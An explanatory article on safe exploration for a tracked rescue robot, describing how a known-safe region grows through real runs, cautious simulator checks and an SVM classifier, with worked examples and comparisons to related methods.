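# Expanding a robot's known-safe region with real runs, simulator checks and an SVM classifier

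## Why a learning robot needs a known-safe region

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score better. Safe exploration is the branch that deals with machines that could break, or break something else, while learning this way. A bad trial that would only waste computing time in software can destroy a physical robot. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts safety methods into two groups: some change what the learner tries to maximise, and others change how it explores, usually by bringing in outside knowledge. Expanding a known-safe region belongs to the second group. The robot treats a limited set of states as safe, stays inside it, and enlarges it as evidence comes in.

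### Learning by trial

A state is the set of variables that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as the pitch of its body and the height of the ground ahead. In each state the robot takes an action, a new state follows, and the robot receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and a rollout is one run of a policy, on the robot or in a simulator. The learner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a rollout, which may mean taking a low reward now to get higher rewards later. Because the learner isn't given the right actions in advance, the robot has to try actions whose results the learner cannot yet predict.

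The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) points out that this can never be safe, because a rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen includes the fatal ones. The danger is greater when the policy with the highest reward is itself dangerous, since learning then steers the robot towards it. More sophisticated methods share the problem. The R-max algorithm, for example, adds a bonus to any action whose outcome the learner does not know well, which makes an unfamiliar cliff edge as attractive as an unfamiliar corridor until the robot has visited them.

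These methods guarantee efficient exploration only if the environment is ergodic, meaning that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) focus on this assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They write that researchers tend to present it as a harmless technical condition, but that it rarely holds in practice. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to where it started. Human learners seem to know this. A novice flying a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again and repeats this a few times. Until more skilled, the novice keeps it low enough that it would still land safely if the power were cut.

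*Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Martin Pecka's thesis proposal at the Czech Technical University in Prague, observes that common algorithms assume an ergodic or even "restartable" world, but a research group cannot simply replace an expensive field robot after each deadly action. Most of the dangerous practice therefore belongs in a simulator, which can be restarted as often as needed. But simulators get some things wrong, so a policy trained only in simulation still has to be tested on real ground.

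### A robot with four flippers

The running example is a tracked robot for urban search and rescue, built to enter places such as collapsed buildings in a person's place. Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues (2016) describe it in detail in *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements*. It has two main tracks, a rotating laser scanner, a robotic arm and four flippers, which are smaller tracks that tilt independently and let the robot brace itself, climb or lower itself gently. A human operator chooses the speed and heading. Controlling all the flippers by hand as well overloads the operator, so the learner controls them.

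The robot's state includes a map of ground heights around it, along with its speed, roll, pitch, flipper angles and the currents in its flipper motors. Water and smoke leave holes in the height map. The ground is also hard to model because tracks slip and rubble shifts under the robot's weight, which is a large part of why learning by trial and error is attractive here.

*Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, 2016) describes a later experiment on a much smaller problem, in which the robot learned to cross a standard wooden pallet. The state has two variables, body pitch and the height of the terrain about 20 cm ahead. The action sets one angle for the front pair of flippers and another for the rear pair. The robot drives forward at constant speed, and the reward is the distance it covers in 30 seconds. A rollout counts as unsafe if the robot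 topples over, hits the ground or the obstacle hard (measured by deceleration), or strikes something with a delicate part of its body, such as a sensor.

That list treats reward and safety as separate quantities, whereas an earlier version of the flipper task included safety in the reward as a penalty. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per metre and loses 5 points for a hard landing. The learner will then choose a reckless route that gains 6 metres, because it still comes out 1 point ahead. Raising the penalty to 50 only means that the route must gain more than 50 metres to be worth a hard landing. Pecka and colleagues note that it is usually unclear how to choose such weights, and that a separate safety constraint also carries over from one task to the next. For example, a rule against toppling applies on a staircase as well as on a pallet.

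### Two ways to be wrong

The true safe set contains every state from which the real robot can avoid damage. Nobody knows this set exactly, because it depends on friction, motor strength, loose bricks and other ground conditions. The robot instead has a known-safe region, the states it currently treats as safe. Despite its name, this region can include unsafe states and leave out safe ones.

| | The real robot can avoid damage | The real robot cannot avoid damage |
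|---|---|---|
| **Treated as safe** | Correct: the robot may enter | False-safe error: the robot may enter and break |
| **Treated as unsafe** | False-unsafe error: the robot stays out for no reason | Correct: the robot stays out |

One false-safe error can end the project, while a false-unsafe error only slows exploration. Pecka and colleagues therefore require that their simulator never pass a policy that is unsafe in the real world, even if it has to reject many safe ones. A robot could easily meet that requirement by treating every state as unsafe, but then it would never go anywhere. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) similarly argues that a safe zone that is too small is practically meaningless, because no policy can accomplish a task inside it.

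The two errors also differ in how easily the robot can discover them. It tends to discover a false-safe error, if only by crashing. With a false-unsafe error, the robot stays out of the state, so no real run ever contradicts the label. A robot that drives only where it is already allowed can become very practised there without ever discovering that the next room is safe. Evidence about that room has to come from something other than driving into it.

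Removing both errors completely is probably unrealistic. In *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning*, Pecka and Svoboda (2014) reviewed methods ranging from simple algorithms to ones that draw on earlier experience or predict the next state, and remarked that absolute safety is apparently unattainable in a continuous and random world. They also discussed the prior problem of how to define safety for a real application.

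### What should count as safe

With its front flippers set correctly, the flipper robot can drive down a step without a bump, but it cannot climb back up. Whether the drive down counts as safe depends on the definition of safety, and the literature has at least three that are relevant here.

Hans and colleagues define safety by damage, calling a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is critical if the robot can still escape unharmed but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. The top edge of the step is critical because one wrong flipper setting sends the robot crashing down. A robot that has tipped over the edge with its flippers folded is in a supercritical state because it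 will crash, even though it has not hit anything yet.

A small simulated gas turbine in the same work shows why the current reward is a poor guide to safety. More fuel gives more power, but it also increases a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, though it never falls below a small minimum, and the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05. If the turbine starts with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 3, the formula of Hans and colleagues gives a reward of about 3.3, well above the damage threshold of −1. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming climbs to 5.4, then 9.2, then 14.7, where the reward is about −5.9. No other sequence of actions prevents the damage, so it was already unavoidable when the reward was 3.3.

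A definition based on damage therefore has to cover what happens later, since a safety check of only the present moment will miss states like this one. Hans and colleagues' rule for exploration is never to enter a supercritical state. A robot that descends the step gently obeys this rule, whether or not it can get back up. Their stricter notion of a safe policy would keep the robot away from the edge.

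Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as being able to return. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that, when the robot is called home at a random moment, brings it from wherever it is to its home state with probability at least δ, a level the user picks. The robot is uncertain about the terrain, so this probability is an average over the terrains it considers possible, and the same return policy must be used for all of them. Knowing that the way home is either on the left or on the right does not help if the robot cannot tell which.

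They tested this on grids much like the step example. Each square has a height from 1 to 5. The explorer can always go down, but it can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights next to it. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel (2011) stress that a move need only be reversible eventually, so a drop that looks unsafe at first can become safe once the explorer has found another way back. On these maps, the R-max explorer got stuck in pits, while the safe explorer explored everywhere it could reach and return from. In one of the 2012 grids, a tempting move was safe with probability 0.8, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The explorer did not make the move with δ at 1, but did with δ at 0.6 or below. A δ of 0.8 was not low enough because the method overestimates the chance of failure, here by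 a factor of two. By this definition, our robot should stay at the top of the step until it knows of a ramp.

The third definition requires only that the robot stay inside a given set of states. Moldovan and Abbeel's workshop paper recommends it where an expert can specify the set, and gives the example of a robot helicopter, for which experienced pilots can name ranges of pitch, roll, speed and so on from which it would land safely with its controls off. Under this definition, the robot may go down the step if the lower floor and every state on the way down are in the set. This is simple to check, but the hard part is specifying the set, and it is hard to see who could do that for a collapsed building. The robot must also be able to stay in the set, which is the idea behind a control-invariant set.

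Moldovan and Abbeel raise a deeper objection to defining safety as a set of states. In their example, two policies pass through the same state. One keeps a safety level of 0.8, while the other repeatedly takes a slightly risky action there and ends in a trap with probability 1. Whether the state is safe therefore depends on what the robot does there and how often, which is a problem for any method that labels states. Labelling state-action pairs does not solve this, because the two policies also share a state-action pair. The problem matters most where small risks add up over many visits, and much less where the outcome of an action is close to certain.

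Pecka and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the return condition is too strict because it rules out every problem in which an action has no inverse, or in which going back to the start is impossible or undesirable. A rescue robot that has to get down to a lower floor may be most useful if it stays there. Moldovan and Abbeel allow for bad luck through δ, but lowering δ does little if the robot has no way back up, since its chance of return is zero once it reaches the bottom. The disagreement is over an assumption in Moldovan and Abbeel's workshop paper that the goal lies somewhere the robot can reach and return from. They expect this to hold in most interesting real problems. Pecka's objection seems right for search and rescue, but a robot that ignores the way back can end up undamaged but stranded, like the crawler stuck in earthquake rubble that Pecka and colleagues give as an example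 of what to avoid. Some later work requires both safety and a way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) checks a safety constraint at each step and whether the robot can reach and leave the states in question.

The flipper work defines safety in terms of damage, so it counts toppling, hard impacts and broken sensors as unsafe, but not being unable to return. Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda proposed the method in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Real Unstructured Environments* (2015), which they presented at a workshop in Seggau, Austria, in February 2015 (*Proceedings of the 20th Computer Vision Winter Workshop*, 2015). Their safety function, which returns safe or unsafe, starts from a core of safe states supplied by a cautious simulator, possibly with some examples labelled by hand. A support vector machine, a type of classifier,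 then extends that core to states the simulator fails to recognise as safe. The method alternates between real runs, in which the robot follows only policies judged safe, and simulator checks of states close to the ones it has just visited, which can add new safe states for the next run.

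## The loop, step by step

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Real Unstructured Environments* (Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda, 2015) specifies in its abstract that the SVM is a Neyman-Pearson classifier, which holds one kind of error below a set limit. The abstract does not list the steps or report experimental figures, so the procedure below is a reconstruction. The cautious simulator and the SVM come from the paper, but how they fit together, including how to perturb a state and when to stop, may differ from the original.

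```
GIVEN  sim   the cautious simulator: returns SAFE or UNSAFE for a state
       H     hand-labelled states (may be empty)
       d     the largest change allowed in a perturbation

1  L <- H, plus a few easy states with their labels from sim
   train classifier f on L
   K <- states labelled SAFE in L, plus states that f calls SAFE
2  run the robot with a policy that stays in K; stop if it leaves K
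3  V <- the states the robot visited
4  P <- copies of the states in V, each changed by at most d
5  for each p in P: add p and its label sim(p) to L
6  retrain f on L and recompute K as in step 1
7  unless K has stopped growing, go back to step 2
```

K is the known-safe region. The listing mentions only states, but the same steps work for pairs of a state and an action.

A robot with an empty known-safe region isn't allowed to move, so step 1 builds a first classifier and a first region from the hand-labelled examples and a few easy simulator cases, such as flat floors and gentle slopes. This region can be tiny, but it shouldn't contain mistakes, because the robot will drive there before the loop has checked anything else.

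Step 2 takes the region and the task's reward and produces a real run. The simplest way to keep a policy inside the region is to remove every action that the safety function classifies as unsafe and let the learner choose from the rest. Labels for actions are useful here because only some flipper settings are dangerous when the robot is at the top of a step. In his thesis proposal, *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Pecka notes that a safety classifier must still be built into the learning without losing efficiency and convergence. A learner that may try only a few actions can easily settle on a poor policy because the better ones lie outside the region. Tracks also slip, so the robot may leave the region even when the policy should have kept it inside. The reconstruction ends the run at that point. Unlike a helicopter, a tracked robot can usually stop and wait for its operator.

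Step 3 turns the sensor data from the run into a list of visited states. These add little to the known-safe region, since the robot was supposed to stay inside it during the run, but step 4 uses them as starting points. It makes slightly altered copies of each visited state, called perturbed states. For example, a visit with the body pitched at 10° and a 12 cm obstacle ahead might produce one perturbed state with a pitch of 13° and another with a 15 cm obstacle. Some perturbed states fall just outside the known-safe region, which allows the loop to explore beyond the region's current edge. This step poses no risk to the robot because the perturbed states exist only in the computer.

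Step 5 starts a simulated robot in each perturbed state, runs the simulation forward and stores the resulting label, safe or unsafe. The simulation uses worst-case assumptions about unknowns such as how well the ground grips. If these assumptions are conservative enough, the robot can rely on a safe label, but a state labelled unsafe may actually be safe.

Step 6 uses the labels from all rounds to produce a new classifier and a new region. The classifier fills the gaps between states that the simulator labelled safe. It can also extend the region beyond them, but to do so it must label as safe some states that the simulator labelled unsafe. A classifier that reproduced every unsafe label would have the same boundary as the simulator, including the simulator's mistakes.

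Step 7 starts the next round. A larger region allows policies that the old one ruled out, so the next run can reach new places. The region can stop growing before it matches the true safe set. This may happen because no state further out passes the simulator check, or because the policy earns a good reward deep inside the region and never goes near the edge, so all the perturbed states are already inside it. The reward therefore strongly influences where the region grows. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents an algorithm, SOOPER, that deals with this more directly. It falls back on a cautious policy prepared in advance to keep real runs safe, but otherwise chooses the runs that should be most informative about the environment.

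### Why the robot has to drive at all

The simulator supplies the labels, but there are too many states to label them all in advance. If body pitch, body roll and the four flipper angles can each take 20 values, there are 20⁶ combinations, or 64 million, even before including the shape of the ground. Most of them would never come up on a real drive. A real run finds some that do, and the simulator can then label mainly the states near those.

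Simulated driving could also produce a list of states, but they might not match the ones the real robot would reach. *Data-driven Policy Transfer with Imprecise Perception Simulation* (2018), later work by the Prague group on the same kind of robot, reports that simulators often model the contact between robot and terrain too inaccurately for a real robot to use simulator-learned policies directly. For example, if the simulated tracks grip where the real ones slip, the simulated robot might climb squarely onto a pallet that the real robot would meet at an angle, and every later state would be wrong too. A simulation that starts from a state the real robot has visited only has to be accurate for the next few seconds.

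In the same work, the group found the robot's sensing difficult to simulate, so they trained a second model to refine the simulator's output. A recorded visit already contains the real sensor noise and holes in the height map.

Real runs also show how well a policy performs. In Pecka and colleagues' 2016 pallet trials, a policy's mean reward was 0.80 in simulation but 0.73 on the robot, and one more round of learning from real runs raised the robot's figure to 0.85. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world, which is close to what this loop does.

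However, the real runs in this loop do not correct the simulator, so driving up the same ramp repeatedly would not change the label the simulator gives it. Pecka and colleagues acknowledge that a physics simulator cannot easily be updated with new samples, unlike the statistical model it replaced in their 2016 method. SOOPER differs here too, because it uses real runs to learn a model of the environment and trains its policy in a simulation built from that model.

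### A slope in three rounds

An invented example with a single state variable, the steepness of the ground, shows how the region grows and where it stops growing. Slopes are safe up to 30°, but the cautious simulator labels them safe only up to 25°. The robot begins by driving on slopes of up to 10°, and a perturbation can change the slope by at most 5°. We assume for now that the classifier only fills the gaps between slopes the simulator has labeled safe, and that the robot drives up to the edge of its region in each round.

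| Round | Steepest slope visited | Steepest perturbed slope | Steepest slope the simulator clears | Region afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 15° | 15° | up to 15° |
| 2 | 15° | 20° | 20° | up to 20° |
| 3 | 20° | 25° | 25° | up to 25° |
| 4 | 25° | 30° | 25° | up to 25° |

The region reaches 25° in three rounds and then stops growing. In round 4, the simulator labels every slope between 25° and 30° unsafe, although the real robot could drive there without damage. Further rounds do not correct these false-unsafe errors, because the simulator gives the same slope the same label every time.

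Only the classifier can recover any of this. If we no longer assume that it only fills gaps, it could move the boundary to 28°, and the robot would gain 3° of slope that really is safe. But it could also move the boundary to 32°, and the region would then include 2° of slope that can break the robot. The simulator labels both 28° and 32° unsafe, so its labels cannot show which boundary is dangerous. The robot relies on the simulator being cautious up to 25°, and entirely on how the classifier generalises beyond that.

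If the robot drives over a 27° slope and comes back undamaged, that is better evidence about 27° than the simulator can provide, but none of the seven steps turns the outcome of a real run into a label. The loop uses a visit only as a starting point for perturbations. After a visit to 28°, it would check slopes up to 33° in the simulator and get "unsafe" for every slope above 25°.

### How far to perturb

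With perturbations of 1°, the slope robot would need 15 rounds to get from 10° to 25°. With 2° it would need eight, and with 15° only one. Each round requires a real drive, which takes time and wears out the robot, so large perturbations have an advantage. Perturbations can also be too small to be useful. If the robot can measure its pitch only to within 2°, its sensors can hardly distinguish a half-degree change from the original state.

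The example as stated gives no reason to avoid the 15° step, because the simulator never classifies a dangerous slope as safe, no matter how far the slope is from anything the robot has visited. Small steps mainly protect against the simulator being less conservative than its designers believe.

Trusting the simulator about a steeper slope requires a smaller assumption about friction if the robot has already stood on one nearly as steep. A robot standing still on a slope begins to slide when the tangent of the slope angle exceeds the friction coefficient, a number that describes grip. Standing still at 10° shows that the coefficient is at least 0.18, but standing at 25° requires 0.47. If the robot has only visited 10°, accepting the simulator's prediction that 25° is safe means assuming much more grip than the robot has demonstrated. After a visit to 20°, the robot has demonstrated 0.36,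 so the assumption is smaller.

Suppose the designers were wrong and the real coefficient is 0.3, so the robot starts to slide at about 17°. With 1° steps, it first slides at 17°, barely past the limit. With 5° steps, it first slides on a 20° slope, and with a 15° step it may drive straight onto a 25° slope. Small steps make it likely that the robot discovers the false-safe error in a milder form, though they don't prevent it. This works for sliding because sliding can start gently. It works much less well for toppling, since a robot that is stable at one angle may fall over on a slope only a few degrees steeper.

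Large perturbations can also create states that make no physical sense, because the variables in a state depend on each other. For example, the pitch of the body mostly depends on the ground underneath. If step 4 changes the pitch from 5° to 20° but leaves the floor flat, the simulated robot starts out hanging in the air at an angle. The simulator drops it, registers a hard impact and labels the state unsafe, even though that state would never have occurred. With a change of 1°, the drop is too small to matter. A better solution is to perturb the ground instead and let the simulated robot settle on it before the test begins.

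The last difficulty is the number of simulations. Checking every whole-degree change of up to 5° in either direction for one angle takes 11 simulations, including the unchanged state. For six angles together, such as pitch, roll and the four flippers, it takes 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, around every visited state. Extending the range to 10° raises the number to 21⁶, or about 86 million, so in practice a team would have to test a random sample. Spreading the same number of simulations over a larger volume leaves wider gaps between tested states, where the classifier has to predict the labels. Larger perturbations therefore make its predictions in those gaps less reliable, even if the simulator labels the tested states correctly.

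A sensible compromise is to start with small perturbations and increase them as long as nothing goes wrong. An earlier method sets the size of its exploratory noise the same way.

### Adding noise to safe actions

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, perturb actions rather than states. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, starts from a baseline policy that performs the task safely but not very well. It first copies the baseline into a memory of cases, each pairing a state with an action. A state is known if it is within a threshold distance θ of the nearest stored case, and unknown otherwise. In a known state, the learner takes the action from the nearest case. In an unknown state, the baseline chooses the action, and during this copying stage the learner stores the state and action as a new case.

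Recording everything the baseline does was not enough. In an informal test on simulated helicopter hovering, García and Fernández stored 600,000 cases over 100 episodes, and the resulting policy still crashed continually. No new state exactly matches a stored one, so each copied action is slightly wrong, and these errors add up until the helicopter reaches a state the recordings do not cover. Combining θ with the baseline worked much better in a car-parking task. It needed at most 207 stored cases, and the car hit nothing while building this memory. After 40 to 50 trials, it drove almost entirely from memory.

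Exploration begins only after this. In known states, the learner adds random noise to the stored action. The noise is Gaussian, so large changes are rare, and its standard deviation, σ, sets the level of risk. García and Fernández suggest starting with σ at 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. In the parking task, the steering command runs from −1 to 1, and the task already adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to make the car less predictable. The first exploratory changes are about 100,000 times smaller than that noise.

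The learner keeps the results of an episode only if its total reward is within 5% of the best episode so far. If a noisy action in a known state did better than expected, it replaces the stored action. Any unknown states from the episode become new cases, so the known part of the state space grows.

Like the Prague loop, PI-SRL starts from safe behaviour, varies it slightly and enlarges the region around it. But PI-SRL carries out the noisy action before checking whether it was a good one. On the invented slope, noise in the steering could take the robot from a 10° slope onto an unchecked 14° one, while the Prague loop would first test 14° in the simulator. García and Fernández write that PI-SRL is completely safe only if one stops after copying the baseline, in which case the learner's performance remains limited by the baseline. All four of their test tasks (parking, balancing a pole, hovering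 a helicopter and running a business) were simulations, so accidents did no real harm.

The growth rule also has a weakness. If an episode passes through a dangerous state unharmed by luck and earns a high reward, the learner stores that state as known, even though the next visit may cause harm. The threshold θ sets how far each piece of evidence extends, and García and Fernández warn that a badly chosen θ can make the learner treat an unknown state as known, which could cause damage. In the Prague loop, the SVM extends evidence to nearby states. Its boundary can follow the labels and lie closer to the evidence in some directions than in others, whereas θ is the same distance everywhere.

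PI-SRL has the advantage of not needing a physics simulator for its safety check. It also has a fallback when the robot strays from known states. Its baseline keeps control until the robot is back in one, whereas the reconstructed loop can only stop the run. García and Fernández do not claim that the baseline always picks the right action in unknown states, but they expect it to be safer than exploring at random. This fallback may be the most important difference for a robot that cannot safely stand still.

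### Perturbing expert demonstrations

The Prague loop perturbs states and tests them for physical danger. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, also perturb states, but they test what the robot can see. Their robot arms have a camera and learn a task by imitating recorded demonstrations. They call a region safe if the learned policy achieves its highest possible success rate when it starts and stays there. They argue that this holds where the goal is in view and the policy's vision system recognises it.

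The method takes each gripper pose in a demonstration and swings it around the goal at a constant distance. It tilts the gripper by a small random amount and adds eight more positions at the corners of a small cube. Filters then remove unsuitable poses. The first computes whether the camera would see the goal from that pose. The second builds a 3D model of the scene from the demonstration images, renders the camera's view from the pose, and uses the policy's own vision network to measure how much this view differs from those in the demonstrations. Other filters limit the distance from the goal, the height above the table and the angle of the gripper. The remaining poses form the safe set, and a recovery controller adjusts the arm's movements to keep the gripper within it.

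Ahmed and colleagues observe that a denser set of perturbations approximates the safe set more tightly, while a sparse one may make the boundary too conservative. Sparse sampling is more dangerous in the Prague loop because the classifier can label the gaps between samples as either safe or unsafe.

In a candy-sorting task with a real Franka arm, one policy succeeded in 55% to 62% of runs without the recovery controller and in 85% to 87% with it. The gains were larger in some simulated tests, where another policy went from 35% to 89% with unfamiliar starting positions, disturbances during the run and new objects in the scene. These success rates measure how often the arm completed the task and don't show whether it damaged anything.

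They also fall short of the "execution guarantee" that Ahmed and colleagues aimed to provide. Formally, the guarantee is that an arm that stays in the safe set will eventually reach the goal, but the real arm still failed in about one run in seven. One possible reason, which they list among the limitations, is that the safe set does not take into account whether the gripper can grasp the object from a given pose.

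Some of the paper's formulas also need correcting. The published algorithm accepts a pose if the product of its two vision scores is at least 0, which is always true because both scores lie between 0 and 1. The experiments must have used a stricter cut-off. The constraint on the recovery controller seems to have the wrong sign. As printed, it would let an arm at the edge of the set move outwards or along the edge but not back inside. This contradicts the paper's condition for staying in the set, so it is probably a misprint.

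The method builds the region once, before the robot starts work, using demonstrations in place of real visits. If the arm needs a larger region later, someone has to record more demonstrations or perturb the existing ones further. The method doesn't need a model of how the robot moves, which would be a great advantage on rubble. But its test would not suit the flipper robot, which may have an excellent view of the floor below while tipping off a step. To predict the impact, the test has to include weight, friction and contact with the ground.

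## How the cautious simulator labels states

The slope example assumed that the simulator never clears a dangerous slope. Pecka and colleagues require this of a cautious simulator. If it labels a state "safe", the real robot can avoid damage from that state. The simulator may still fail to clear some safe states, so the states it does clear form a subset of the true safe set, possibly a small one.

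A cautious simulator can be less accurate than an incautious one. For example, if 60 of 100 states are safe, one simulator might label 98 states correctly but make two false-safe errors, so it is not cautious. Another might label only 70 correctly and reject half of the safe states, yet still be cautious because all 30 of its mistakes are false-unsafe errors.

### The worst case over the unknowns

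A simulated run needs a value for everything that affects the outcome, including friction, the robot's mass and the shape of the ground. Nobody knows these values exactly, and the measured state is slightly wrong too. A cautious label has to cover all the possibilities:

```
label(x) = the minimum of S(x + e, θ)
           over every θ in Θ and every e in E
```

Here x is the measured state and e is a possible measurement error from a range E. Each θ is one complete set of values for the unknowns, and Θ contains every set that the designers consider possible. S is 1 if the simulated run ends without damage and 0 if it doesn't. Two friction values and three pitch errors give six runs. If the robot topples in just one of them, the minimum is 0 and the state is labeled unsafe.

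The formula doesn't specify what the robot does during the run, so the simulation also needs a controller. This could be the policy under test or a routine that stops the robot and braces it with its flippers. The controller has to be the same for every θ, because the real robot can't tell which θ it is facing. If the robot survives every run, the state is safe, provided the real robot can use that controller. If the robot fails in any run, the unsafe label may still be wrong, because another controller might have succeeded, but the requirement allows this kind of error.

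A run should also continue until the robot is at rest or has reached a state already known to be safe. If it stops earlier, a state may be labelled safe only because the damage hasn't happened yet. The gas turbine described earlier, for example, was already certain to suffer damage three steps before the damage happened.

The formula meets the requirement under three assumptions. The real friction, mass and ground must lie in Θ, the real measurement error must lie in E, and the simulator must predict damage whenever a real robot with those values would be damaged. The last assumption is about the physics, so widening the ranges doesn't make it true.

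### Building the simulator

Pecka and colleagues built their simulator for the pallet task with the Open Dynamics Engine, which treats a robot as a set of rigid bodies and calculates the forces where they touch something. They approximated the robot's shape with boxes and cylinders, and estimated its weights, centres of mass and friction coefficients by hand. The simulator checked each rollout for the toppling, hard impacts and sensor strikes described earlier.

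They describe several ways to make such a simulator cautious. For some quantities, a close estimate is enough, which they say is easy to get from the robot's computer-aided design model. That model contains nothing about the ground. For unknowns with a large influence, such as how the tracks interact with soil, they recommend running the simulation with several values and keeping the worst outcome. They also suggest adding noise to the simulator's inputs and outputs. Input noise serves as e in the formula, and output noise serves as a safety margin. For example, if the robot can withstand a deceleration of 20 m/s² and the simulator may be off by 3 m/s², a simulated impact of 18 m/s² should count as too hard.

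Pecka and colleagues expect this to work for most real systems, provided the simulator can reproduce all the important interactions. That condition is reasonable for a wooden pallet on a laboratory floor, but much harder to check for a collapsed building, where nobody has a list of the important interactions.

In the pallet experiment, the simulator labelled about 2,000 whole rollouts that began in front of the pallet. The loop in the previous section needs labels for many starting states, and each state needs repeated runs, so the loop depends even more on a fast simulator.

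### Fast simulation of tracks

Tracks are hard to simulate quickly because each one is a loop of rubber or metal that touches the ground in many places at once and has to slip sideways whenever the robot turns. In *Fast Simulation of Vehicles with Non-deformable Tracks*, Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda (2017) describe Contact Surface Motion, the shortcut they had used for the pallet task.

The method simulates the track as a solid block with no moving parts. At each time step, usually a millisecond, the physics engine finds the points where the block touches the ground. For an ordinary object, the engine calculates the friction force needed to stop the two surfaces from sliding past each other, up to a limit set by the friction coefficient. For a track, it calculates the force needed to make them slide at the track's speed, up to the same limit. If the track speed is 0.3 m/s, friction pushes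 the robot forward until it moves at 0.3 m/s. If the friction limit is too low for that, the robot moves more slowly, which simulates slipping. For turns, the method points the friction forces along circles around the centre of the turn.

Pecka and colleagues compared this with other track models by driving a real rescue robot over several obstacles and repeating the drives in simulation, ten times for each model. The table gives their results for a 30-second pallet crossing, with their summed errors divided by 300, the number of moments measured. The angle error combines roll, pitch and heading. The last column is the time a notebook computer took to simulate all the test drives, which together lasted 110 seconds.

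| Track model | Mean position error | Mean angle error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact Surface Motion | 17 cm | 5° | 39 s |
| Four wheels per track | 39 cm | 5° | 48 s |
| Eight wheels per track | 53 cm | 5° | 82 s |
| No friction, robot pushed by a virtual force | 15 cm | 6° | 33 s |
| 2 cm plates with ridges | 26 cm | 12° | 2,241 s |

The frictionless model did slightly better on position and speed, but it slid when it was supposed to stand still on a staircase. In the wheeled models, the simulated robot sometimes got stuck when the edge of the pallet touched the track where two neighbouring wheels overlapped. This could produce a false-safe error, because getting stuck doesn't count as damage and the simulated robot never reaches the far edge of the pallet, where the real one might crash down.

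Contact Surface Motion crossed the pallet without such problems, but it turned too quickly on a circular path. It also can't represent grousers, the ridges that help a track dig in, so the group raised the friction coefficient to imitate them.

These tests measured how closely the simulated robot followed the real one. Each model's parameters were also tuned to make the match as close as possible, whereas a cautious simulator has to err on the side of predicting danger. An average error of 5° is good for planning a route, but it matters a great deal if the robot is within 5° of toppling. On the staircase descent, the average error was about 8°. A safety margin would also have to cover the largest errors, which can be much bigger than the average.

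### Why 50 clean runs are not a worst case

Friction can take infinitely many values, so nobody can run the simulation for every θ in Θ. Testing only the lowest and highest values could miss the worst one, which may lie between them. For example, a robot with very little grip may never get onto an obstacle, and one with plenty of grip may drive straight over it, but one with a moderate amount might climb halfway, slip and fall back.

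The usual alternative is to pick parameter values at random and keep the worst result. If 2% of the plausible values lead to failure, each random run has a 98% chance of missing them. The chance that 50 independent runs all miss them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and the simulator would then return "safe" even if its physics were perfect.

| Share of values that lead to failure | Chance that 50 runs miss them all | Runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
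|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

If a team checks 1,000 perturbed states that each have this 2% weakness, using 50 fresh random values for each, the simulator will label about 364 of them safe. The classifier then learns from those labels as if they were correct. Using the same 50 values for every state would take just as many runs and could make the labelling errors worse, because a gap in the sample would affect many neighbouring states at once.

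The friction of a particular wet floor is more or less fixed. If it is one of the bad values, the robot may crash on every attempt there, and otherwise it may never crash. So the 2% also doesn't mean that the robot crashes on one drive in 50.

More runs help, and a fast track model makes them practical. At the speed Pecka and colleagues measured, a five-second simulation with Contact Surface Motion takes about 1.8 seconds, so 50 runs for each of 1,000 states take about a day. With 2 cm plates, the same work would take about two months. A team can also search for failures deliberately by choosing new values close to those that nearly caused one. This usually finds rare failures sooner than random sampling does, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

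### Ground the robot cannot see

The simulator needs the shape of the ground around the robot before any of these runs can start. The flipper robot's laser scanner takes three seconds per sweep. The map in *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* covers a 50 by 200 cm area around the robot, divided into 10 cm squares. This gives 100 heights, some of which are often missing.

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to interpolate between the known heights, but this produces a smooth surface on which a hole full of water looks like level ground. The 2016 work instead considers the different heights a missing square could have. It does this with a statistical model learned from drives in which an operator chose the flipper positions, rather than with a physics simulator.

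For each of five flipper settings, the model predicts a probability distribution for q, the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Dangerous choices carry such a large penalty that a negative q counts as unsafe. If some heights are missing, the model averages its prediction over their possible values. The safety measure S is the probability that q is at least 0, given what the robot can see. The robot may use a setting only if S exceeds a limit ε.

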